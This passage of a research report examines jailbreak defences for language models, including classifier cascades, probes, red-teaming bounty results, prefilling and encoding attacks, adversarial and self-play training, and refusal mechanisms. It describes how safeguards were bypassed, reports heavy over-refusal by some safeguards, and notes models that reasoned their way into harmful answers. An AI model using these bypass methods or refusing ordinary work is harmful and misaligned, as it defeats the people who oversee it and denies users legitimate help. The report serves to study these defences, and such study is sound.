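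The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable as a product. A later version used smaller classifiers and improved training. It blocked over 95% of a large set of automatically generated jailbreaks, compared with 14% for the model alone, and refused only 0.38 percentage points more traffic than the unguarded model. But this version covered only chemical weapons. With rules for biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as well, the same method refused about 1.74% of traffic. When the paper appeared, human testers had tried to break only the prototype.

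Anthropic then opened a system designed to block questions about chemical weapons to public attack for a week in February 2025. It reported 339 participants and roughly 3,700 hours of attacks. Nobody got past the system's defences on all eight test questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. Anthropic accepted one of their jailbreaks as universal and judged another borderline, partly because the person who found it had to supply parts of the answer to the last question. The other two did not meet the contest's criteria for a universal jailbreak.

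Anthropic points out that the demonstration favoured attackers in two ways. An automatic grader told them whether an answer contained enough detail, which a real attacker could learn only by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas normally it could investigate users who repeatedly triggered them and retrain them if it found a weakness. Both points are fair, but the second means the demonstration did not test rapid response. It does suggest how fast a response would have to be, since a few hundred motivated people needed less than a week to get past the classifiers. Anthropic spent up to eighteen days on its new classifier for Fable 5 in June 2026.

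### Judging the answer together with the question

After more testing, Cunningham and colleagues traced many of the remaining failures to the separation between the two classifiers. The output classifier received the answer without the question, so if a user told the model to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", the answer seemed to be about cooking. Splitting a request into harmless-looking pieces exploited the same separation, because the input classifier received only the request and the pieces came together only in the answer.

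The second generation uses an exchange classifier, which checks the question first and then rechecks the whole conversation as the answer grows. Testers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the older design, and two in 226,000 queries to the new one. As before, "high-risk" means that the attack succeeded on more than five of eight questions. Four of the 13 vulnerabilities in the older design worked on all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours to find, by the testers' estimates. Only one of the two in the new design worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours. The exchange classifier needed 50% more computation than the pair of classifiers it replaced, because a larger model now had to check the answers.

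### Cascades and probes

Cunningham and colleagues reduce the compute needed by first screening every exchange with a lighter classifier. It passes suspicious exchanges to the more accurate classifier, which makes the decision. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because each one leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

Suppose an accurate classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, and a lighter one uses a third of a unit. If the lighter classifier runs on every exchange and the accurate one runs on about 10%, the average is 1/3 + 0.1 × 1, or about 0.43 units, 43% of what running the accurate classifier on everything would use. The lighter classifier accounts for 77% of that average. In practice, the whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the original exchange classifier, but a newer, more efficient version of the accurate classifier provided a threefold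 saving by itself.

A cascade of two classifiers saves money, but it isn't defence in depth, because an attacker only has to fool one of them. The system blocks an exchange only if the first classifier flags it and the second then classifies it as harmful. Cunningham and colleagues reduced this risk by setting the first classifier's threshold low enough to catch the vast majority of attacks from their internal tests. An attack unlike those could still get past the first classifier and never reach the second, which is better at detecting harm.

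Since most of the remaining cost lay in the first stage, the group replaced it with a probe. As a model writes, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, at each layer. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds the results together with a constant, and converts the sum into a probability:

p(harmful) = σ(W·ψ + b)

Here ψ is the list of activations, W the weights, b the constant, and σ a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The model has already done most of the computation by producing ψ. For an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, the group estimates that a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate classifier takes about 8 billion, more than 20,000 times as many.

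Training such a probe is awkward because the label "harmful" applies to a whole exchange, which may begin with several harmless sentences. Ordinary training would push the probe towards treating those sentences as suspicious. The group averaged the probe's raw scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word could not set off an alarm, and gave the most weight in training to the points where the probe was most confident of harm. Training then penalises confident false alarms heavily and low scores on harmless openings very little.

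The probe also improved accuracy. Its scores agreed less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other, which suggests that the probe picks up different signs of harm. For suspicious exchanges, the final system averages the two scores, weighting the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%. Anthropic also argues that attackers will find a model's internal activations harder to manipulate than its output. That is plausible, but the red teaming tested the whole system and can't isolate this effect.

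The four systems compare as follows, with the computing cost of the rebuilt first generation set at 100.

| System | Computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Test queries | Vulnerabilities per million queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation, rebuilt | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
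| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's reported 87% drop in refusals compares the final system's rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% published for the original system. But compared with the rebuilt version in the table, refusals fell by about a third, and the final system refused slightly more than the cascade. The saving in computation is the clearest gain, because it doesn't depend on how hard anyone tried to break the system.

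### How much the red teaming proves

The drop from 13 vulnerabilities to two could be luck, because the exchange classifier received only about a quarter of the queries in that comparison. If both designs had been equally weak, it would have had between three and four of the 15 vulnerabilities on average, and two or fewer about one time in four. The final system's single vulnerability is only slightly stronger evidence, since an equally weak system would do that well about 15% of the time.

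Together, the three newer systems had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If they were only as robust as the older design, a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in 22, so the second generation is probably more robust. The later tests were also somewhat harder on the defence, because Anthropic raised the top reward to $35,000 and gave testers sample questions with marking schemes. But these calculations treat each vulnerability as a separate discovery, and one tester can submit several versions of the same idea.

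The failure to find a universal jailbreak is similarly limited evidence. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions. If such discoveries came at a steady rate, that result would still be compatible, at the usual 95% level, with one as often as every 580 hours, or about a week and a half of full-time work for ten people.

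Schell's warning about trusting a failed break-in applied to the cascade. Testers in the bounty programme found no jailbreak that got answers to all eight questions, and on that basis an earlier abstract of the paper presented the cascade as the production-grade system. A footnote in the later version adds that expert testers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. A developer worried about well-funded attackers therefore needs tests by people with comparable resources.

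### A patch or a change of design

Defenders of patching might count the second generation as a success, while critics might say that Anthropic succeeded only by redesigning the safeguard. The details favour the critics on one point, because an ordinary patch would have trained the old output classifier on examples of coded answers, whereas Cunningham and colleagues gave a classifier the information it had lacked. They used their ordinary input classifier for the new job without special training, so the improvement came mainly from the added information rather than from training on particular attacks.

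It still falls well short of security by design. Coded answers remain possible, and the system decides whether to block them using a learned estimate that has no guaranteed limit on its errors. Both generations therefore count as patches in a test of Williams-King and colleagues' prediction. It may be fairer to say that Anthropic redesigned the safeguard without fixing the model's underlying weakness.

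The improvement was also not especially fast, since the two papers appeared a year apart. Rapid response can retrain a classifier on a new family of attacks, but it would not by itself reveal that the classifier needs to process the question along with the answer. Someone has to notice that several jailbreaks share a cause. Anthropic's researchers had turned to classifiers partly because fine-tuning the main model on successful attacks did not generalise reliably, for instance from ordinary text to code. A developer that relies on fast patches therefore also has to do slower work on the structure of its defences and withstand attacks in the meantime.

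### Tests by outsiders

Most jailbreak research tests models without the filters used in commercial products. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran ten published attacks on seven models, using 417 harmful requests, and checked both the prompts and the answers with six filters. Nearly every attack was detectable by at least one filter. The most effective attack on GPT-4 Turbo succeeded 97% of the time without filters, but five of the six filters caught every attempt.

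The choice of filter made a large difference. An attack that disguises requests as programming tasks succeeded against GPT-4o 71% of the time. It got past OpenAI's moderation filter at both checks in 41% of attempts, Meta's Llama Guard in 13%, and o3, an OpenAI reasoning model used as a filter, in only 2%. However, o3 took about seven seconds per sample, compared with 0.03 seconds for Llama Guard.

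The study makes the filters look better than they are, because nobody adapted the attacks to them and, Xin and colleagues say, the budget ruled out large numbers of attempts. One of the six filters, Prompt Guard, flagged every harmless request in the test, so its detections mean very little. Llama Guard wrongly flagged 6% of harmless requests and o3 flagged 14%. These requests were deliberately close to harmful ones, such as a history of bomb technology, so the rates on ordinary traffic would be lower. Over-refusal can be worse when a model controls a machine. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), every safeguard made attacks on simulated robots less successful, but one blocked 91% of safe instructions.

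Two other tests from 2026 covered a wider range of systems. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) gave each system the same harmful prompts twice, once plainly and once as jailbreaks. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% for the plain prompts to 18.65% for the jailbreaks. Plain prompts thus produced unsafe answers more than half as often as jailbreaks did, so many systems fail even against an attacker with no skill. Some systems showed little or no increase, but the paper cautions that a model may have failed to understand the disguised request.

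FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) tested commercial providers' safeguards and found them uneven. Good results from one company's classifiers are therefore weak evidence of how well a rival's model is protected, and an attacker can choose the weakest provider whose model is capable enough. FAR.AI recommends much of what Anthropic built, including independent filters on inputs and outputs and monitoring of the model's internal signals.

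### Patching in service

The best evidence that old jailbreaks stay blocked comes from another Anthropic paper, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). It tested 28 jailbreaks from bounty reports, expert testers and published research on 25 harmful biology questions. The classifier in use at the time blocked most of the jailbreaks nearly every time. This fits the claim that a developer can accumulate defences against known attacks, but the paper doesn't report how long each jailbreak worked before Anthropic blocked it. One automated attack still evaded the classifier 92–100% of the time, so a well-resourced attacker could still get past it.

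The same paper found that jailbreaks do less damage to the answers of stronger models, so developers can take less comfort from that damage than they had. Zhu and colleagues report that the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its benchmark performance under attack, while the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6, with its longest reasoning, lost only 7.7%. Stronger models can decode a disguised request and still have capacity left to answer it well. The loss may remain larger in long practical tasks, since a preliminary experiment of that kind found an average drop of 40%. Even so, they advise developers not to count on poor answers as a layer of defence.

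An outside report also raises doubts about patching speed. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a December article on a Greek technology site, relays a researcher's complaint that a jailbreak described in July still works on Anthropic's chatbots and that the company doesn't answer emails about it. This is one person's account, and a developer may reasonably leave a low-risk jailbreak open while it works on worse ones. If the account is accurate, though, the delay came after detection, when rapid response is supposed to be strongest.

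Layers can also fail without a clever prompt. During the first bounty programme, a software error let testers receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer, so one report briefly looked like a universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues concluded that bugs in the surrounding software can work as jailbreaks. A larger lapse came to light in August 2026. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company disclosed in its own risk report that the classifiers had been inactive for contractors' conversations for 11 months. The developer has to check that every route to the model passes through the safeguards, since better training data would not have prevented this lapse.

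## Whether a fix carries over to attacks it was not trained on

A patch that stops only one known jailbreak gives little lasting protection, because rewording a prompt is easy. If it also stops variants that nobody has tried, each fix blocks many attacks at once, and patching could get ahead of the attackers. Rapid response did well on altered attacks, but Peng and colleagues did not test it against attackers trying to get around it. How far a fix carries over depends on what a model learns from refusal training, and on whether that training includes attacks aimed at the model's current weaknesses.

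### Why refusals fail on unfamiliar requests

The usual explanation comes from Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*. They asked two leading models of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, what tools a person needs to cut down a stop sign. Both models refused, but Claude answered when they asked the question in base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits.

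They call this failure mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers almost every kind of text, including enough base64 for a large model to learn to read it. Safety training uses far fewer examples, and these are more ordinary requests, probably none of them in base64. The model can therefore still follow instructions in the encoded question, but its tendency to refuse doesn't carry over. GPT-4o may have answered the Japanese question about breaking into a car for the same reason.

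Safety training can fall further behind as models improve. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker OpenAI model, gave harmful answers to only 3% of the base64 requests, mostly because it could not read them. GPT-4 could read them and gave harmful answers to 34%. Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models would not solve the problem by themselves, because safety training may not cover each new ability. They called for "safety-capability parity", meaning safeguards as sophisticated as the model they protect. For example, a filter would need to decode base64 to flag a harmful request written in it.

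Their other explanation is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can make these aims conflict. One attack tells the model to begin its answer by agreeing enthusiastically. The instruction looks harmless, so the model follows it, and a refusal is then an unlikely continuation. This worked on GPT-4 for 22% of the 32 test requests. When the researchers asked for a neutral greeting instead, the rate fell to 6%, so the content of the opening mattered.

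Anthropic had apparently trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role play, which protected it against most role-play attacks but not against other kinds. In one study of 32 requests, the most effective role-play jailbreak from a public sharing site worked on GPT-4 for 75% of the requests and never worked on Claude, which even refused a harmless request presented in the same way. But for every request, at least one of the study's 28 attacks got a harmful answer from Claude.

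These models are now obsolete, but *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls the explanation a prominent hypothesis, and adds that researchers don't fully understand why safeguards fail against particular attacks. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests mismatched generalisation by combining techniques that a model can resist one at a time, and presents the results as confirmation. Twenty techniques make 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three, so a developer who has trained against each technique separately has covered very little of what an attacker can try.

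### Refusals that depend on the first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, traced another weakness to the opening of the answer. Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96% of its answers to 330 harmful requests with one of two stock refusals. The version without safety training gave harmful answers to 69% of them. When the researchers started that version's answers with a short refusal phrase, the rate fell to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase. The model had already learned in pretraining that text that starts as a refusal usually continues as one. Safety training could therefore make the model look safe by changing little more than the opening.

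The probability of a harmful answer h to a request x is a product:

P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(h₂, h₃, … | x, h₁)

Here h₁ is the first token of the harmful answer, and the second factor is the probability of the rest once that token is in place. If training reduces the first factor to zero, the product is zero even if the second factor is 1, and the model will pass ordinary tests. But if an attacker can supply h₁, which is called a prefilling attack, only the second factor matters. Some services have let users write the start of the model's answer, and anyone who runs an open-weight model can do so. Llama-2-7B-Chat continued harmfully 42% of the time when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57% of the time when given the first 40.

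Safety training tends to change only the opening of a model's response, for two reasons. People who write example answers have no reason to write one that begins harmfully and then turns into a refusal. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so the reward can't penalise what would have followed.

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 256 harmful requests, and half the time the training answer began with up to 100 tokens of harmful text before the refusal. After this training, prefilling attacks, in which the attacker supplies the start of the answer, succeeded only 3–5% of the time. The training also helped against an attack that was not in the examples, in which a computer search finds a string of characters to add to the request. That attack's success rate fell from 37% to 18% on one set of requests and from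 66% to 19% on another. Ordinary answers became only slightly worse. The fix targeted a cause that the two attacks share, and it carried over, but it worked less well on the attack it was not designed for.

*ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes shallow refusal as the known condition of current models. It has the model assess the request before committing to an answer, which moves the effect of safety training from the stock opening of a refusal to the assessment. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) changes the order of the training. The new order suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method between the 20th and 100th tokens of an answer, and the models resisted prefilling attacks better.

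*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) studies small open-weight models under a prefilling attack, in which the attacker writes the start of the model's reply. On one model, the attack cut refusals from 100% to 3%. A probe on that model's activations at the end of the request gave an average harm score of 0.98 to the requests the model went on to answer, about the same as to those it refused without the attack. The attack couldn't have changed that score, because the model computes those activations before it reaches the attacker's words. But the result shows that the model can represent a request as clearly harmful and still comply.

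Kwon then added the harm signal back at different points in a short stretch of text, consisting of the attacker's words and the next 18 tokens. Restoring it in the first half brought back refusals 42% of the time, compared with 6% for the second half and 9% for the first token alone. The weakness is therefore near the start, as Qi and colleagues thought, but it extends beyond a single token. The attack worked through the same mechanism in a model with no safety training, which suggests that it mainly exploits the ordinary tendency to continue a text. If so, there may be no faulty safety component to repair.

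A developer could use the internal signal directly, as Anthropic does with the probe in its classifier system. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that the signal becomes clearer as a harmful answer gets longer, if the system inserts the marker that normally opens the model's turn and reads the activations there. That could catch a harmful answer after it has begun. But probes also have trouble with unfamiliar material. Kwon's probe gave harmful requests an average score of 0.97 when they were worded like its training examples and 0.49 when they were not. Training it on more varied requests made it more sensitive, but raised its false alarm rate on harmless questions that sound dangerous from 12% to 64%.

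### How models represent refusal

Over-refusal may be hard to avoid partly because of how refusal works inside a model. In 2024 researchers reported that a single direction, meaning a fixed pattern of change to a model's activations, controlled refusal. Removing it made models comply with harmful requests, and strengthening it made them refuse harmless ones.

Later work has complicated this. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found regions of up to five dimensions in which every direction controlled refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), Joad, Hawasly and colleagues compared the directions for 11 groups of refusals, including refusals of dangerous requests, requests with missing information and harmless requests. The directions differed considerably, with most pairs scoring between 0.4 and 0.6 on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1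 means identical. Yet strengthening any of them had almost the same effect, making the model refuse more of everything. The choice of direction mostly changed the style of the refusal.

In the three models tested, no simple internal control raised refusals of harmful requests without also raising refusals of harmless ones. This helps explain why crude fixes so often increase over-refusal. It doesn't prove that better refusal must bring more over-refusal, because fine-tuning can make subtler changes than adding one direction.

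In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for a separate part of the weights that holds safety behaviour, which a developer could protect while retraining everything else. In one experiment, they fine-tuned models on mathematics problems mixed with harmful examples, then removed the part of the change that overlapped with the supposed safety directions. This reduced both harmfulness and mathematical ability. They found no separable safety component in any of the five open-weight models they studied, which had at most 7 billion parameters, though a more complicated kind of separation could still exist. The result is consistent with the experience that safety behaviour shifts between releases, and it means a developer can't easily lock a patch in place before further training.

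### Training against an attacker that keeps changing

Ordinary safety fine-tuning uses a fixed collection of attacks. In adversarial training, the developer searches for a new worst-case attack at every step and trains on that. The method comes from image recognition, where its aim is usually written as

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ in S of L(θ; x + δ, y) ]

In this formula, θ is the model's weights, x is a training image and y is its correct label. E is the average over all such pairs. The symbol δ is a change to the image, and S is the set of changes the attacker may make, such as altering every pixel by a tiny amount. The loss, L, measures how wrong the model's answer is. The inner part finds the permitted change that misleads the current model most. The outer part adjusts the weights to reduce the error on that changed image. After this adjustment, a different change may mislead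 the model most, so the search starts again.

Training on a fixed collection of attacks removes the inner search, so the model can do well by learning the peculiarities of those examples, and an attacker only has to find something different. According to Nasr and colleagues, this happened in image recognition, where models trained on changes computed in advance, or found by a weak search, soon failed against adaptive attacks. Only a search inside the training loop produced meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of change included in S. For example, a model trained to withstand tiny pixel changes may still fail on a rotated picture.

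Language makes both parts of the method harder. Nobody can write down the set S of all rewordings that keep a request's meaning. The search is also slow, because an attacker has to swap whole tokens and can't make small adjustments as with pixels. One well-known method takes 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to find a single 20-token string. Repeating that for every example at every step of training would be impractical. In late 2025, skilled people were still better than algorithms at breaking language models' defences, whereas in image recognition, algorithms that needed little compute had done better than any person could.

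A developer can reduce the computation needed for the search by changing the model's internal activations instead of the text. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, tested one such method on Llama 3.1 8B, another of Meta's open-weight models. It almost eliminated harmful answers, but the model's compliance with a set of harmless requests fell from 92% to 0.4%. Another model's compliance fell from 95% to 55%. An attack on the activations need not correspond to any text a person could write, so training against it may teach the model to refuse far too many requests.

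### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

The October 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues is the broadest test of whether defences for language models work against new attacks. Of the 12 defences it tested, three add protective wording to the prompt, three retrain the model, four put a filter around the model, and two use a secret check that an injected instruction should disrupt.

The researchers used four kinds of attacker. The first followed gradients, which show how each change to the input would affect the output. The second was a language model trained with rewards to write better attacks. The third was the automated search, in which a language model rewrote the most promising inputs. The fourth was the public competition, which had 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. For each defence, the researchers picked the attackers they thought most likely to succeed.

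All three retrained models failed in nearly every test. Circuit Breakers, a defence against jailbreaks, failed on every request in HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. StruQ, which trains a model to keep instructions separate from data, failed in every case the researchers tried. MetaSecAlign, the injection defence mentioned earlier, failed 96% of the time, compared with the 2% its developers reported.

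The detailed prompt injection results allow a closer comparison because they include the same models without the defences. The static attack here is one standard injection template, and the adaptive attack is the automated search, limited to 800 queries per case.

| Model and defence | Static attack success | Adaptive attack success | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
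| Llama 3.3 70B, no defence | 35% | 100% | 14 | 57% |
| The same model with MetaSecAlign training | 5% | 96% | 37 | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no defence | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Gemini with Protect AI filter | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| Gemini with PIGuard filter | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| Gemini with PromptGuard filter | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Gemini with Model Armor filter | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |

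By the static test, MetaSecAlign made the model seven times safer. Against the search, it lowered the success rate by only four percentage points. It did make the attacker work harder, since the median number of queries rose from 14 to 37, but 37 automated queries are still very few. (The medians leave out cases where the search never succeeded.)

The PromptGuard and Model Armor filters barely reduced the success of the static attack, so their poor results against the adaptive search are weak evidence about whether a good patch carries over to new attacks. PIGuard stopped the static attack completely and did best against the search, but with it in place Gemini completed only about half as many ordinary tasks. Some of PIGuard's apparent strength may come from blocking too much. The search also received each filter's confidence score after every attempt, an advantage most real attackers lack.

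The gap between the participants' 100% success rate and the search's 69% overstates how much better people were, because many people worked on each of the 29 cases while the search ran only once on each. The best individual who tried all 29 broke 75% of them.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power to find out whether each defence would fail at all. They did not study how much effort that takes, so a defence that fails after a week of expert work would count the same as one that fails after a minute, although a developer would care a great deal about the difference.

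Of the 12 defences, they also tested only two against jailbreaks. This matters because an injected instruction can look like an ordinary request, such as a note about updating a calendar, whereas a jailbreak usually has to produce a harmful answer that a classifier can examine. The study did not include Anthropic's classifiers, which also examine answers, but one automated attack in Zhu and colleagues' tests nearly always got past the one then in use.

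### An attacker trained alongside the model

Liu and colleagues tried to bring the changing attacker into language-model training through self-play. A single model takes both roles. As the attacker, it rewrites a request to get past the defender. As the defender, it answers. A separate model scores the exchange, and both roles learn from the result, so an attack that works now gives the defender something to learn from and pushes the attacker to find another. The game has its own version of the min-max formula:

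min over π_A of max over π_D of E[ r(y_A, y_D) ]

The attacker uses strategy π_A to write a prompt y_A, and the defender uses strategy π_D to write an answer y_D. The score r runs from −1 to 1, with negative values for unsafe answers, and E is the average over prompts and answers. The attacker tries to lower the average score, and the defender tries to raise it.

Liu and colleagues prove that the defender answers every prompt safely if the game reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. The defender can always give a plain refusal, which scores zero, so its average score at equilibrium is at least zero. If some prompt led to a negative score, the attacker could do better by using that prompt every time, pushing the average below zero. This contradicts the equilibrium, so no such prompt exists.

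The guarantee is weaker in practice because real training doesn't reach an exact equilibrium, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, and because "safe" means only that the scoring model judged the answer safe. A defender that refused everything would also satisfy the theorem. To prevent blanket refusal, half of the starting requests are harmless ones that the attacker makes look suspicious, and the defender loses points for refusing them.

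Self-play gave better results than training on a fixed set of attacks. The largest model in the study, Qwen2.5 14B, originally gave harmful answers to 74% of a set of disguised requests. Training on fixed attacks reduced this to 51%, and self-play reduced it to 37%. After self-play, the model still answered 97% of harmless requests written in a similar style, down from 99%. Self-play without extra training on ordinary conversation reduced harmful answers further, to 27%, but the quality of the model's general answers dropped sharply.

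Part of the benefit of self-play came from more varied attacks. An attacker trained against a fixed defender ended up using one tactic in 86% of its attacks, while in self-play no tactic accounted for more than 30%. Self-play took about 44–48% longer than training on fixed attacks.

Self-play helped more against some kinds of attack than others. An automated method that keeps rewording a single prompt succeeded against the 14B model 22% of the time before self-play and 11% after. The success rate of a method that plans an attack over a whole conversation fell only from 76% to 66%, and across the three Qwen models it still succeeded 62–80% of the time after self-play. The training game consisted of single exchanges, so it did not cover long conversations. Similarly, in image recognition, robustness covered only the changes included in training. Letting the attacker hold long conversations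 during training might help, but each round would require more computation.

### Reasoning about a written policy

OpenAI used another approach for its o1 models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes teaching a model the text of the developer's rules, whereas in ordinary safety fine-tuning the model has to infer them from many examples.

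OpenAI starts with a reasoning model trained to be helpful, without any safety data. It puts the relevant part of the safety policy into the system prompt and has a model reason about a request. A scoring model that has access to the policy filters the results. OpenAI then removes the policy from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the filtered results, so that it learns to recall the rules without being shown them. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards answers that follow the policy.

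OpenAI's main example bears directly on mismatched generalisation. In 2023 Wei and colleagues noted that GPT-4 could not reliably follow instructions in ROT13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places along, but that a later model might. By their argument, this would create a new gap for attackers. In OpenAI's example, a user asks in ROT13 for help with avoiding the police. The o1 model uses its new ability to read the cipher, which could also help an attacker, to decode the request in its reasoning, compare it with the policy and refuse.

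In 2024, OpenAI reported that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o and two rival models, refused fewer harmless requests, and generalised well to situations unlike those in its training. In a system card published the same year, OpenAI called the o1 family its most robust models so far. These are a developer's results on its own models, and they are two years old. The speaker in *Paradigms and Robustness*, a talk published by FAR.AI, welcomed the improvement but said that extra reasoning doesn't fix every attack, for instance when the policy is ambiguous about a borderline case.

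A more recent paper, *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026), raises doubts about how much the reasoning itself contributes. It studied four open-weight reasoning models, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. A probe on the activations at the first token of the reasoning predicted whether the model would ultimately refuse with up to 88% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. After the first fifth of the reasoning, the outcome rarely changed. Turning reasoning on changed the usual outcome for at most 30% of requests, and no model improved on both harmful and harmless ones. Several training methods meant to encourage deliberation mostly made the models refuse more often.

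This weakens the idea that a model given more time to reason will detect a disguised harmful request. Encoded requests may be an exception, because the model has to decode them before it can judge them. Training on a policy could still improve the model's first judgement, even if the written reasoning adds little afterwards.

Reasoning can also make models less safe. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) found that after training on harmless reasoning tasks, some models reasoned their way into answering harmful requests with no attacker involved. Adding a small amount of safety reasoning to the training data largely corrected this. *Self-Guided Adaptive Safety Alignment* (2025) describes attacks that take over a model's safety reasoning to get past a refusal, and cites reviews concluding that stronger reasoning alone doesn't remove such risks.

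*Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2025) trains a model to recover from a flawed argument placed at the start of its reasoning, a remedy similar to Qi and colleagues' recovery examples. The model did better than one with standard training in all five tests with unfamiliar jailbreaks, which included requests disguised as programming tasks and requests hidden in innocent stories. This is good evidence that the fix carries over, because the jailbreaks changed the prompt rather than tampering with the reasoning as the training had.

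Other recent papers report even higher figures. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) tested models with 7 billion parameters against three automated attacks absent from their training. Standard fine-tuning stopped 83% of the attacks on average, and the paper's best method stopped 98%. *SAVeR²* (2026) reports 97% against the same three attacks. But these attacks are all general-purpose methods from 2023, and Nasr and colleagues criticise researchers for testing new defences with such methods without adapting them. Most of the 12 defences in their study had also looked nearly perfect before the adaptive attacks.

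Their study does include later OpenAI reasoning models, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini. It gives detailed results of the automated search for GPT-5 Mini, on which the static injection never worked. With no added defence, the search succeeded against GPT-5 Mini in 75% of cases, with a median of 58 queries per success. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, it succeeded in every case, with a median of 13 queries. The comparison can't show which part of OpenAI's training made the difference, and because it concerns injections, the result might differ for jailbreaks. Nasr and colleagues expected that running several searches in parallel would break GPT-5 Mini as well. If they are right, its training made attacks harder without ruling them out.

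## Whether jailbreaks are getting costlier to find and quicker to fix

A defence that makes attacks harder but not impossible may still be good enough, as long as new jailbreaks keep getting harder to find and developers keep getting faster at fixing them. Independent testers have measured the effort needed to find jailbreaks several times since 2025, but there are far fewer figures on repair times.

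### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested more than 30 leading models and works with several developers to find and report weaknesses in their safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two unnamed systems released six months apart. In tests of biological misuse, an expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for the earlier system and more than seven hours for the later one, about 40 times as long. AISI calls a jailbreak universal if it works across a range of malicious requests and gets answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards, though it sets no percentage threshold.

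The expert broke the earlier system with a publicly known attack but had to invent a new one for the later system. Patching therefore helps even when it stops only known attacks, because the next attacker has to start from scratch. But the comparison rests on a single timing for each system, and AISI doesn't say whether the same company made both, so the gap may partly reflect a difference between developers.

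The time needed to jailbreak a model varies widely by company and type of request. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's red teaming, Davies (2025) says that some companies' latest models took around 30 minutes to break and others around five hours. On one model, requests about biological misuse took about five hours and other harmful requests about 10 minutes. Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric" and says the team had still broken every model it tried.

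AISI says biology is better protected because companies have put more effort into protecting it, and because it has fewer innocent uses than many other subjects, so strict safeguards block less useful work. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which covers models released in July 2026, shows a similar gap between biology and cybersecurity. On deliberately difficult test cases, OpenAI's monitoring system caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology material and 80.6% of the high-risk cybersecurity material.

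More capable models are not reliably harder to break. AISI compared models' scores on a difficult science exam with their resistance to attack in a public competition. The R² was 0.097, so capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation in resistance. AISI concludes that the effort a company puts into its defences matters most.

OpenAI's own tests fit this conclusion. Without its outer safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in its family, resisted jailbreaks about as well as the less capable GPT-5.5. OpenAI then used new training techniques aimed at robustness for the next generation, GPT-6 Astra. On OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, up from 59% for Sol. A developer that stops investing in safeguards therefore shouldn't expect its next model to be safer just because it is more capable.

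### The institute's results in 2026

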